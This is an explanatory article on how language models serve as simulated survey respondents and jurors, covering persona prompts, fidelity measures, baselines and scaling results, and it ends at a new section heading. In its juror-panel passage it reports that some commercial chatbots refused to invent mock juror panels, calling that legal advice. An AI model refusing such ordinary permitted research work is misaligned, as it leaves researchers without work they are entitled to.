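# How the choice of language model affects the reliability of simulated jurors and survey respondents

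## Asking a language model to answer as a person

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. It can answer a survey question, and if the prompt describes a person first, the answer shifts toward what the training text associates with people of that description. Since about 2022, social scientists, market researchers and lawyers have collected such answers alongside those of real people, and sometimes in place of them.

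A simulated respondent is a language model's answer to a question, given as if by a described person or a member of a described group. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "silicon sample" for a collection of such answers, and much of the literature still uses it. Simulated answers are attractive because they are cheaper and faster to collect than answers from people. Their fidelity is still an open question. Fidelity means how closely the simulated answers match those of the people they stand for on a stated measure, such as the gap between two percentages.

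### From a profile to an answer

A study of this kind starts from a population frame, a list or dataset describing the people whose opinions it aims to simulate. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) took 7,530 real respondents from the 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Study (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. Each record supplied a profile of age, marital status, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics.

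A script then inserted each profile into a template to make the persona prompt, the text that specifies whom the model should answer as. The prompt gave the year of the survey and described the person as "you", including age, income, preferred party and how closely "you" follow politics. It also included instructions to answer from this person's perspective, using only the political knowledge this person would have. Next was a question modelled on the human questionnaire, about how "you" feel toward the Democratic Party, Muslims, immigrants and thirteen other groups on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo replied with a small table, and the script stored the numbers. About thirty runs for each real person produced 3.6 million ratings.

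Two things can go wrong here, and they are separate. The mix of profiles may not match the population, or the model may answer wrongly for a given profile. Argyle and colleagues put the division in a formula. If *V* is a vote and *B* a personal background, then

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) · P(*B*), summed over all backgrounds *B*.

The survey supplies P(*B*), the share of people with each background. The model supplies only P(*V* | *B*), the probability of a vote given that background. Using real profiles therefore takes P(*B*) from data but does not test the model's estimate of P(*V* | *B*).

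The two errors can also offset each other. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 30% of one and 70% of the other say yes, so the true figure is 50%. If the simulated sample contains the groups in a 70:30 ratio and the model's yes-rates are 40% and 80%, the simulated total is 52%, close to the true figure. Correcting the mix to 50:50 raises the total to 60%, because the wrong mix had been offsetting the model's ten-point overestimate in each group.

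Some researchers let the model invent the profiles as well, which seems a poor idea based on Harrington and Stillwell (2026), *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*. They asked commercial chatbots to make up panels of twenty realistic US federal jurors and have each juror rate, from 0 to 10, how incriminating a confession was. Some chatbots refused on the grounds that this would be legal advice. One produced a 102-year-old who was part marine biologist and part DJ. Another produced Michael Scott, the lead character of the television comedy *The Office*, described as a white man in his forties from Scranton, Pennsylvania, who managed a mid-sized paper company.

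### Base models, post-training and "stronger" models

The answers also depend on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict text. In post-training, developers then teach it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. A base model cannot really follow an instruction to play someone, but it will continue a document. Argyle and colleagues, who used the 2020 model GPT-3, therefore wrote their backstories in the first person ("I am male", "I am a strong Republican") and let the model continue the text. A post-trained model such as ChatGPT can follow the instruction directly. Post-training also changes how varied the answers are, which matters a great deal for surveys.

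A reasoning model is a post-trained model that writes out intermediate steps before giving its final answer. Users can often set how much reasoning it does.

Capability means a model's general strength. A "stronger" model can be one that is larger, with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one that is newer, one that scores higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU-Pro, or the same model given more time to reason. These often go together, but not always. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and examined size, reasoning effort and test scores separately. Only a few model families come in enough published sizes to isolate the effect of size. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 more recent models, including GPT-4.1, chosen as the strongest GPT model without reasoning,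 and the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. If GPT-5.4 simulates people better than GPT-4.1, that result alone cannot show whether the improvement comes from its being newer or from its reasoning.

### Three ways of reading the answer

Researchers usually want a response distribution, the share of a group that picks each answer, and they have three main ways to get one from a model.

**Repeated sampling** comes closest to a poll. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. The answers vary because the model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In one version of the method, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) took five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. Five answers can only yield shares in steps of 20 points, so a view that 8% of people hold will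 appear as either 0% or at least 20%. More samples reduce this problem but take more computation. The researcher can also ask many different personas once each and count their answers.

Researchers can use **token probabilities** instead of counting answers. A token is the unit of text a model predicts, either a word or part of one. The researcher labels the options A, B, C and so on, and records the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the standard procedure, which rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one. If "A" has probability 0.42, "B" has 0.18 and the rest belongs to other tokens, the rescaled probabilities are 70% for A and 30% for B.

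Reading a model's next-token probabilities takes little compute and gives exact values, but those values may reflect an option's letter as much as the opinion it stands for. Hou and Wang note that when researchers shuffled the order of the options, many models' distributions moved toward an even split. Most providers also reveal only the few likeliest tokens, and a reasoning model's first token is part of its reasoning rather than its answer.

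**Stated percentages**, which the literature calls verbalized distributions, are the percentages a model writes for each answer option when asked. For a question about how much people trust vaccines, with four options from "a lot" to "not at all", the model might write 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. Researchers can ask once about a whole group, or once per persona and average the results, as in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026).

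A model's answers to repeated questions, its stated percentages and its token probabilities can disagree sharply. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model choosing among 300 airports kept returning to a very narrow set when asked for one destination at a time, but spread the probability over 34 or 35 destinations when asked for percentages in a single request. A model may describe a distribution correctly in words and still fail to sample from it, which *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". For example, a model told to simulate a coin with a given chance of heads should put that probability on the token for heads, but the models' probabilities were badly off.

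Hu and colleagues found that stated percentages consistently beat token probabilities for post-trained models, so they used token probabilities only for base models. That seems a sensible default, though the question isn't settled. Hou and Wang describe a comparison of eight methods on political questions in which restricting the model to the listed options did best overall.

Percentages stated by a model also don't show how opinions are related. If 40% of a group favours one policy and 40% favours another, these may or may not be the same people. Studying how opinions are related requires each simulated persona to answer the whole questionnaire, either all at once or in sequence. If the model answers each question separately, only the persona's profile links the answers.

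### The first claims and the first warning

Argyle and colleagues made the original case that language models might simulate survey respondents. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real ANES respondents, followed by an unfinished sentence about voting in a given year, and recorded the probability that it would fill in the Republican candidate's name. For 2012, the average probability was 0.391, while the proportion of real respondents who voted Republican was 0.404. The figures were 0.432 and 0.477 for 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 for 2020, after GPT-3's training text ended. In another study, people read short word lists describing Democrats and Republicans, and judged 61.7% of the human-written lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans.

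The voting result is less impressive than it looks, because the backgrounds included party and ideology, which make it easy to guess how a strong Republican votes. The model's votes matched those of strong partisans 97% of the time in all three years, but matched those of pure independents only 53% to 62% of the time, when random guessing would match about half.

Bisbee and colleagues then ran the larger test described above, and the results worried them. ChatGPT's average ratings were all within one standard deviation of the human averages and mostly in the right order, but its answers varied much less than real people's. When the team used the simulated answers to estimate how each trait relates to each attitude, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign.

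The results also changed over time. The team ran an identical prompt in April and July 2023, before and after OpenAI updated ChatGPT. The July ratings were closer together. On the fitted line, two groups 40 points apart in April were only 30 apart in July. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) cites a similar case, in which two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers to 27% of a set of opinion-poll questions. The results of a human survey also change when someone repeats it, but that change may reflect a shift in public opinion, whereas these changes come only from the software.

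These models are now old, but *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from GPT-5.4 also diverge meaningfully from the human ones, with both a quick method and a slower one.

### Why lawyers want lay answers

Cheap access to ordinary opinion would also be useful in law, because many legal tests depend on how an ordinary person would see something. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. Criminal courts consider how a reasonable juror would understand a confession with a co-defendant's name blacked out, or whether jurors can follow an instruction to disregard something. Contract and consumer cases can depend on what an ordinary buyer would take an advertisement to mean.

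Judges mostly rely on intuition to decide what a reasonable person would think. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) opens with *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), in which a television commercial seemed to offer a fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points. The judge held that no reasonable person would have taken it for a real offer, but she had no evidence of how the teenagers in the audience had taken it. Some scholars think polling is irrelevant because the reasonable person is an ideal and not an average. Arbel suspects that this view is partly a way of coping with the lack of data.

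Surveys and mock juries are expensive. Arbel cites an estimate of $65,000 for a single federal survey, and prices from a few thousand dollars to $60,000 for mock juries. A US agency that wants to question ten or more people must also get clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, a process that includes a 60-day public comment period. Argyle and colleagues ran their word-list study on GPT-3 for $29. Companies already sell simulated jurors to trial lawyers, though Harrington and Stillwell complain that such tools typically come without published tests against real jurors.

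The best-known judicial experiment appears in a concurring opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, decided by the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a US federal appeals court. The parties disputed whether Snell's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. The court decided the case on another ground, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately to explain that he and a clerk had asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and then whether installing such a trampoline counts. ChatGPT answered that it could, while Google's Bard answered that it depended on the definition. Newsom thought surveys of the public were "wildly impractical" for judges, and that chatbots might help alongside dictionaries but should never replace judgment.

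This had no population frame or persona prompt and took only one answer per question, so it was not a simulated survey. Newsom saw part of the problem and advised trying several prompts and models, reporting all of them, and perhaps asking the same question many times and noting the percentage of yeses. But that percentage measures how consistently one model answers one prompt, and 90 yeses in 100 runs does not imply that 90 people in 100 would say yes. Only real people's answers to the same or similar questions can show whether the two figures are close. Newsom also worried that people with little internet access would be less represented in the training text, which more runs would not fix.

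### Piloting, adding and replacing

How much fidelity is enough depends on the job.

The least demanding use is piloting, such as trying out wordings, spotting a confusing task or choosing which of twenty ideas to test on people. Argyle and colleagues recommended this, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that marketing researchers have proposed simulated samples mainly for these early stages. Because a human study follows, a false lead wastes time but does not become a false finding. Choosing between designs requires only that the model rank them correctly, while planning the size of a study also requires answers that vary as much as people's do. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in partisan hostility since 2012. They got 129 from the human data but only 16 from ChatGPT's answers, which showed a larger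 effect and half the spread. A study of 16 people would have been far too small.

Researchers can also add simulated answers to a human sample through calibration. Some people answer the real questionnaire, the model answers for them too, and the researcher uses the differences to estimate the model's error and remove it from a larger set of simulated answers. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that calibration keeps the model from biasing the estimate if the method's assumptions hold. A poor model then costs money and adds little precision, but it does not make the conclusion wrong.

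Replacing the human sample requires the most reliability from a model, because there are no human responses left to reveal its errors. Researchers who do this usually show that a model matched people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, since a match in one setting cannot rule out a systematic error in another.

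Collecting more simulated answers does not help either. In an example from Hou and Wang, 45% of people would answer yes to a question, while the model answers yes 50% of the time. With 100 simulated answers, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true figure 81% of the time. With 1,000, it does so only 11% of the time, because the interval narrows around the model's 50% rather than the public's 45%.

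Replacing people with language models is also most tempting where the models' answers are hardest to check against human ones. Neumann and colleagues' list of proposed uses includes simulating hard-to-reach populations and rating material that could harm human readers, and Hullman and colleagues mention simulating people from the past, whom nobody can survey.

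## Measuring how close simulated answers come to human ones

The same simulated answers can score well on one measure of fidelity and poorly on another. Some measures compare a model's response distribution with a group's, some compare answers person by person, and some assess differences between groups. Each measure also needs a baseline, because "60% accurate" means little without knowing how well a crude guess would do.

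### Distance between response distributions

A simple and widely used measure is total variation distance, or TVD. For each answer option, take the difference between the human share and the model's share, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total:

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|, summed over all options *k*.

Here *P* is the human response distribution and *Q* is the model's. The result is the share of answers in one distribution that would have to change to match the other. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

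Suppose people split 70/20/10 over three options. A model that answers 60/25/15 is off by 10, 5 and 5 points, so its TVD is 0.10. A model that answers 95/4/1 is off by 25, 16 and 9 points, which gives 0.25.

Whether 0.10 is a good result depends on the question. If people split almost evenly, a blind guess also lands close to them. The SimBench score of Hu and colleagues therefore compares the model's error with the error of the uniform distribution *U*, which gives every option the same share:

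S = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*)).

A perfect match scores 100, uniform guessing scores 0, and anything worse than uniform guessing scores below 0. In the example, TVD(*P*, *U*) is about 0.367, so the 60/25/15 model scores about 73 and the 95/4/1 model about 32. A test that checked only the top answer would pass both models, because both get it right.

This formula fails when people split exactly evenly, because the denominator is zero, and it can give extreme scores when they split almost evenly. If people split 35/33/32, a model with a TVD of only 0.05 would score −200. The published score therefore replaces the denominator with the average of TVD(*P*, *U*) over all questions in the dataset. If that average were 0.25, the −200 would become 80, and the scores of the two models in the first example would change from 73 to 60 and from 32 to 0. A published score is an average over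 many questions, and it depends partly on how lopsided the human answers in a dataset are. The best of the 45 models scored 40.8.

TVD also ignores the order of the options. If a model wrongly moves 20% of answers away from "strongly agree" on a five-point scale, the TVD is 0.20 whether they end up at "agree" or at "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance, which some papers call earth mover's distance, accounts for how far the answers move. It gives 0.2 steps for the first error and 0.8 for the second, so it is usually the better choice for rating scales.

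Other measures make large errors look smaller. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares simulated answers to a security survey with those of human experts. The models looked well aligned on Jensen–Shannon divergence, an information-theory measure with a fixed maximum, but most of them did much worse on a score built from the chi-square statistic. The 95/4/1 model above also looks much better on Jensen–Shannon divergence, where one minus its divergence is about 0.91, than on SimBench, where it scores 32.

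### Matching people and matching a population

Researchers who have each respondent's own answer can also count how often the model gives the same one. This count can favour the wrong model, even though it seems like a stricter test.

Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes, and nothing in their profiles shows which 60. A model that answers "yes" for everyone is right 60% of the time, but its distribution of answers is 100/0 instead of 60/40. A model that answers "yes" for a random 60% of people has the correct distribution, but is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time on average.

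Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, prove a more general version. They count a model as accurate when its most probable answer is the one the respondent gave. Suppose people with a certain profile choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the only such person in the dataset chose B. A model with exactly these probabilities gets no credit because its top answer is A, while a model that puts all its probability on B gets full credit despite a TVD of 0.70 from the true distribution.

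That reversal depends on who happened to be in the dataset. It averages out over many respondents with the same profile, since A is the most common answer. But a model that always answers A has the same expected accuracy as the model with the exact distribution, so the tie remains however many people the researcher adds.

For numerical answers, the usual measure of individual accuracy is mean absolute error, the average size of the miss regardless of direction. Mean signed error shows whether a model tends to answer too high or too low, but misses in opposite directions cancel out. If three jurors rate a confession 2, 5 and 8 and a model answers 5 for each, the mean absolute error is 2 and the mean signed error is 0. Neither measure shows that the model gave the same answer for all three jurors. Harrington and Stillwell report both measures for simulated jurors, and GPT-4.1 had almost no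 signed error (−0.04) but missed by an average of 2.52 points out of ten.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested whether a prompt change that predicts individuals' answers better also predicts the population's answers better. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 respondents to the 2022 US General Social Survey. The models predicted each person's answers to two questions, one on whether vaccines are safe and one on confidence in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The six prompts differed in where party appeared in the profile and whether the text read as a casual description or a formal survey record.

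Their measure of individual agreement was weighted kappa, which for this purpose is

κ = 1 − MSE / D.

MSE is the mean squared error, and D is the squared error expected if the predictions were unrelated to the answers. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. D grows when the predictions are more spread out, so κ can rise even when the errors do not shrink.

κ rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, though only seven of the gains survived a correction for multiple testing. The effect on response distributions was less consistent. On the question about federal oversight, the formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's κ by 0.046 on average but also increased the Wasserstein distance between its response distribution and the human one by 0.036, from a starting value of 0.37. The same change brought the other two models' distributions closer to the human one. Claude's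 squared error rose slightly, so its gain in κ came from a change in the mean and spread of its predictions rather than from greater accuracy.

A follow-up tested the formal prompt's two changes separately. Listing the profile as labelled fields raised Claude's κ and improved its distribution, while the formal wording had no detectable effect on κ and made the distribution worse. The conflict between the two measures was therefore avoidable, at least here. It was also rare, since 15 of the 17 clear changes in Wasserstein distance were improvements, but measuring only individual agreement would have missed the exception.

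### Group gaps and effect sizes

Much survey research is about differences between groups, and a model can get the overall result right while getting those differences wrong. A group gap is the difference between two groups' averages, or between the shares of each group that pick an answer. In Huang and Lee's sample, 70% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, a gap of 52 points. A simulated gap of 30 points would understate the difference, and one of 70 points would exaggerate it.

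Researchers also measure how much more accurately a model predicts some groups than others. These accuracy gaps need careful interpretation because some groups answer less consistently to begin with. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, surveyed 1,052 US adults and asked them the same questions again two weeks later. They also simulated each participant, using Claude Opus 5.5 in the 2026 revision. When the model had only demographic traits, its accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups, but the groups' own consistency over the two weeks differed by 5.2 points.

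Experiments measure the effect of a treatment, such as reading one version of a message instead of another. The usual effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If simulated answers vary too little, *d* is too large even when the averages are correct. For example, if a message moves people's ratings by 5 points and the standard deviation is 25, *d* is 0.2. A model that reproduces the 5-point difference but whose answers have a standard deviation of 10 gives a *d* of 0.5.

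Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and their simulations. Simulations given only demographic traits produced effects that were typically 8.2 times as large as the human ones. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced this to 4.9 times, and the effect sizes in that version correlated with the human ones at 0.92 across the five experiments. Five experiments is a small number for a correlation, but the result suggests that a model can be useful for ranking treatments even when it can't estimate how well they work.

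*Beyond Averages* (2026) simulates responses to 12 kinds of sales promotion and separately scores the averages, the ranking pattern across promotions and the full distributions.

### The Population Fidelity Score

Comparing gaps two at a time becomes unwieldy when there are many groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) combines three quantities into one score. Each uses the earth mover's distance between two response distributions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

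**Accuracy** is one minus the average distance between each group's human distribution and the model's distribution for that group.

**Adaptability** measures whether groups differ as much in the simulated answers as in the human ones. It is the median distance between pairs of groups in the simulated answers, divided by the median in the human answers. If this ratio is above 1, the score is its inverse, so a model that halves the differences and a model that doubles them both get 0.5.

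**Structure** measures whether the groups that differ most in the human answers also differ most in the simulated ones. It is the rank correlation between the human and simulated distances over all pairs of groups, with negative values counted as 0.

The Population Fidelity Score is the geometric mean (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3), so a zero on any component makes the score zero. The paper illustrates this with three groups whose average attitudes are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and three imaginary models that all reproduce the distribution for the whole population exactly.

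| Model's error | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all three groups the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes the groups' averages out to 3.34, 5.00 and 6.66 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Swaps two of the groups | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

da Silva and colleagues then scored real models on four questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, with more than 600 demographic groups per question. Over 164 combinations of model, question and way of reading the answer, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06. Models did give different groups different answers, but which groups differed had little to do with the survey.

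The structure figure is probably somewhat too low. Some groups contain as few as 20 respondents, so part of the human pattern is sampling noise, and a second human survey would not score 1 either. But noise alone seems unlikely to explain a figure of 0.06. Most models were also fairly small, with up to about 31 billion parameters. The choice of a geometric mean matters too, since an ordinary average raises the mean score from 0.24 to 0.45.

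### What a model should beat

Uniform guessing is the easiest baseline to beat, since people don't split evenly on most questions. A model that does worse than uniform guessing is worse than no model. Park and colleagues' results on the General Social Survey show how much the choice of baseline matters.

| Source of the predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
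| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Next to random guessing, Claude with demographic traits looks impressive. It is only about one point better than giving everyone the most common answer.

The equivalent baseline for groups is to give every group the average distribution of the whole population. In the Population Fidelity tests, this baseline matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164 combinations, which explains how accuracy could be so high while structure was close to zero. In the juror study, Harrington and Stillwell compare the models with a similar baseline, a human error of 2.03 points that they call a "noise floor". This is the average distance between a juror's rating and the group's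 mean, so a program that gave every juror that mean would have exactly the same error.

A harder baseline is a statistical model that has the same information about each person but involves no language model. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) notes that most studies of simulated respondents leave this comparison out. Huang and Lee included it, using an ordered logit, a standard regression for ordered answers. With the same six traits, the regression had a clearly higher κ than the language model in four of six comparisons and a smaller absolute error in five. The comparison somewhat favors the regression, which learns from other people's answers to the question it predicts, while the language models saw none. The regression's better results still count against the language model when a researcher already has a few hundred human answers, but the regression can't be used if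 nobody has asked the question.

The most demanding reference is how often people give the same answer when asked twice, because a simulation generally can't be expected to match people better than they match themselves. Some studies therefore divide a model's accuracy by this retest figure. This can make a model look better than it is. For example, 60.4% becomes 76%, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. A model can also exceed the retest figure. Someone with a 60% chance of saying yes on any given day agrees with their own earlier answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always predicts "yes" for this person is right 60% of the time.

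When no retest is available, a second sample of people can serve as the reference. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, use one to test whole questionnaires. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measure how far each real respondent is from the nearest simulated one. They then divide the 95th percentile of these distances by the same percentile for the distances between real respondents. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people cover the population about as well as another human sample would.

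Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey, where a lower score means the simulated answers are closer to the human ones. A program that drew each answer independently, in proportion to how often people gave it, scored 1.16, even though its simulated people hold random combinations of opinions. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that also reproduces how answers to pairs of questions go together, scored 1.04. With more reasoning or a larger model, such as GPT-5.4, some results matched or slightly beat the independent draws, but none beat the copula. Both programs had access to the answers of the people they were imitating, so their scores show how much a human sample helps more than what a language model could do without one.

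## Whether more capable models simulate surveys better

SimBench, whose scoring formula appears above, covers more kinds of task than any other test of whether the models that score best on general benchmarks also come closest to human answers. Hu and colleagues built it because most earlier studies had tried a few models on one narrow task, and their results contradicted each other.

The benchmark combines 20 existing datasets, with respondents from more than 130 countries, and turns every item into a multiple-choice question with a known distribution of human answers. Some of the datasets are opinion surveys, such as OpinionQA for the United States and Afrobarometer for African countries. In others, people chose between gambles, resolved moral dilemmas, rated jokes or guessed the answers to factual questions. In 7,167 test cases, the model had to estimate how everyone in a dataset answered,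 and in another 6,343, how one group answered, such as people aged 30 to 49. The overall score averages the scores on these two parts, where predicting an even split across the options scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100.

| Model | SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 28.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 27.61 |
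| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 23.76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | −12.04 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | −21.36 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, but its average error was still about 59% of the error from assuming that people split evenly on every question. Most of the 45 models scored below 20. Ten scored below zero, meaning their predictions were less accurate than that assumption.

### Size and training compute

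In the four model families that Hu and colleagues could compare at several sizes, each doubling of the parameters added a roughly similar number of points to the score. The gains seem to shrink at the largest sizes, however. Qwen2.5 Instruct gained about 10 points per doubling between 3 and 32 billion parameters, but only about 3 per doubling between 32 and 72 billion.

Published models differ in more than size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing 85 base models with the same architecture and source of web text, which differed only in size and training compute. The most compute used to train a model was 100 times the least. The paper tested how well the models predicted answers to the World Values Survey from 17 countries and regions, people's choices in psychology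 experiments, and the 2019 answers of Americans who had taken part in earlier waves of a long-running study.

The error on each task followed a power law:

log *L* = *β* log *C* + *α*.

*L* is the error, *C* is the compute, and *β* is negative, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. Compute alone explained 85% of the variation in error between models on the World Values Survey, 97% on the psychology experiments and 88% on the long-running study. This is good evidence that models gain some of their ability to predict survey answers from ordinary training on text, without special training on surveys.

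Ziems and colleagues' forecasts from these lines are less convincing. The best published model they tested had an error of 0.48 for Myanmar, and they estimate that about 83 times more compute would bring it close to zero. But a power law never reaches zero, and if their slope of −0.25 is the *β* in the formula, 83 times the compute would divide the error by about three and leave it at 0.16. They are more pessimistic about the long-running study, where the best model predicted 65% of answers correctly and they estimate that five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times the compute.

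### Which general abilities matter

For eight of their models, Hu and colleagues correlated SimBench scores with scores on general tests. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was 0.79 with a test of following instructions, 0.71 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and only 0.48 with competition mathematics.

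Eight models is a very small sample for ranking these correlations. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and about −0.3 to 0.9 for mathematics, which overlap.

Ziems and colleagues found a similar pattern in 35 published base models of up to 70 billion parameters, which makes the pattern more believable. For Canadian respondents, fidelity correlated most strongly with scores on tests of everyday common sense, and much less with scores on programming and multi-step reasoning. That seems plausible, since predicting what Canadians think about family or trust requires familiarity with ordinary people and little technical skill.

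The link also depended on whom the model was simulating. A single score for a model's general ability explained 60% of the differences in fidelity between models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The more often the names of a region's ten largest metropolitan areas appeared in a sample of training text, the better general ability predicted fidelity there, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Choosing a stronger model is therefore more likely to help when simulating populations that people write about a lot in English.

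### Opinions, choices and unwelcome traits

SimBench scores varied widely between datasets. Models did best on ordinary survey questions, where people state an opinion or describe themselves. They did worse when people had to make a choice, such as which gamble to take or what to do in a moral dilemma.

The models did very badly on questionnaires about Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) and belief in conspiracy theories, and on ratings of jokes. Even the best models often did worse than a prediction that split answers evenly across the options. Hu and colleagues connect this with post-training, which discourages assistants from expressing such attitudes. That explanation fits the two questionnaires better than the jokes, where models may just be poor at predicting what people find funny. However, GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism,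 far above its overall score.

Predictions of some behaviour don't improve with scale either. In about a third of the psychology experiments that Ziems and colleagues used, lower error hardly translated into more correct predictions of people's choices. These included studies of risk aversion and of how people apply what they learned in one task to a related one. To check whether the models merely lacked practice, the team trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the experiments. The largest models then beat the smallest by a statistically significant margin on two tasks that had scaled well, but not on four of the five that had scaled worst.

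### More time to reason

Giving a model more time to reason, another way to make it stronger, barely improved scores on SimBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when Hu and colleagues let it reason at length. The score of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini rose from 27.77 at low effort to 28.99 at high effort. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4.1's score from 34.55 to 33.11 and DeepSeek-V3's from 32.89 to 33.16.

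Hu and colleagues suspect that explicit reasoning makes the answers too rational, while real people often go by rules of thumb. I expect this excess rationality to matter most when a model answers as an individual person. In these tests the post-trained models estimated percentages for a whole group, so the explanation only partly fits.

Later models show much the same. Park and colleagues tried different settings for Claude Opus 5.5 on 64 of their participants and 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and neither more reasoning effort nor written step-by-step reasoning changed the accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 did need less help than GPT-4o, and they gave it a minimal prompt. For GPT-4o, they had added notes on each participant, which a model wrote from the viewpoint of several social sciences, and had made GPT-4o reason through every option.

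Reasoning did help in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), which asked models to predict the conclusions of experiments run in real-world settings. Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 61% to 68%, of GPT-4 Turbo from 66% to 76% and of GPT-4o from 75% to 78%. Each of these questions has one correct answer that a model can reach by reasoning, whereas a response distribution is more like a fact about the population that a model has either learned or not.

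### Predicting the results of experiments

The figures without step-by-step reasoning, 61%, 66% and 75%, also rise steadily with each generation. The best-known result on experiments comes from a slightly earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, meaning that the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond in each condition, and the difference between conditions gave a predicted effect. These predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

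*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the published version, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training text ended, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. It also stayed high for prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the result did not depend on one company's system.

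The predicted effects were systematically too large. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because predictions exactly three times the true effects would still correlate perfectly with them. Correlations were lower in 15 megastudies (experiments that test many treatments at once) outside the main archive, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that the 2024 correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups. So GPT-4 could already rank treatments in an ordinary survey experiment, but it still had difficulty predicting who responds to which treatment.

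### The claim that capability does not matter

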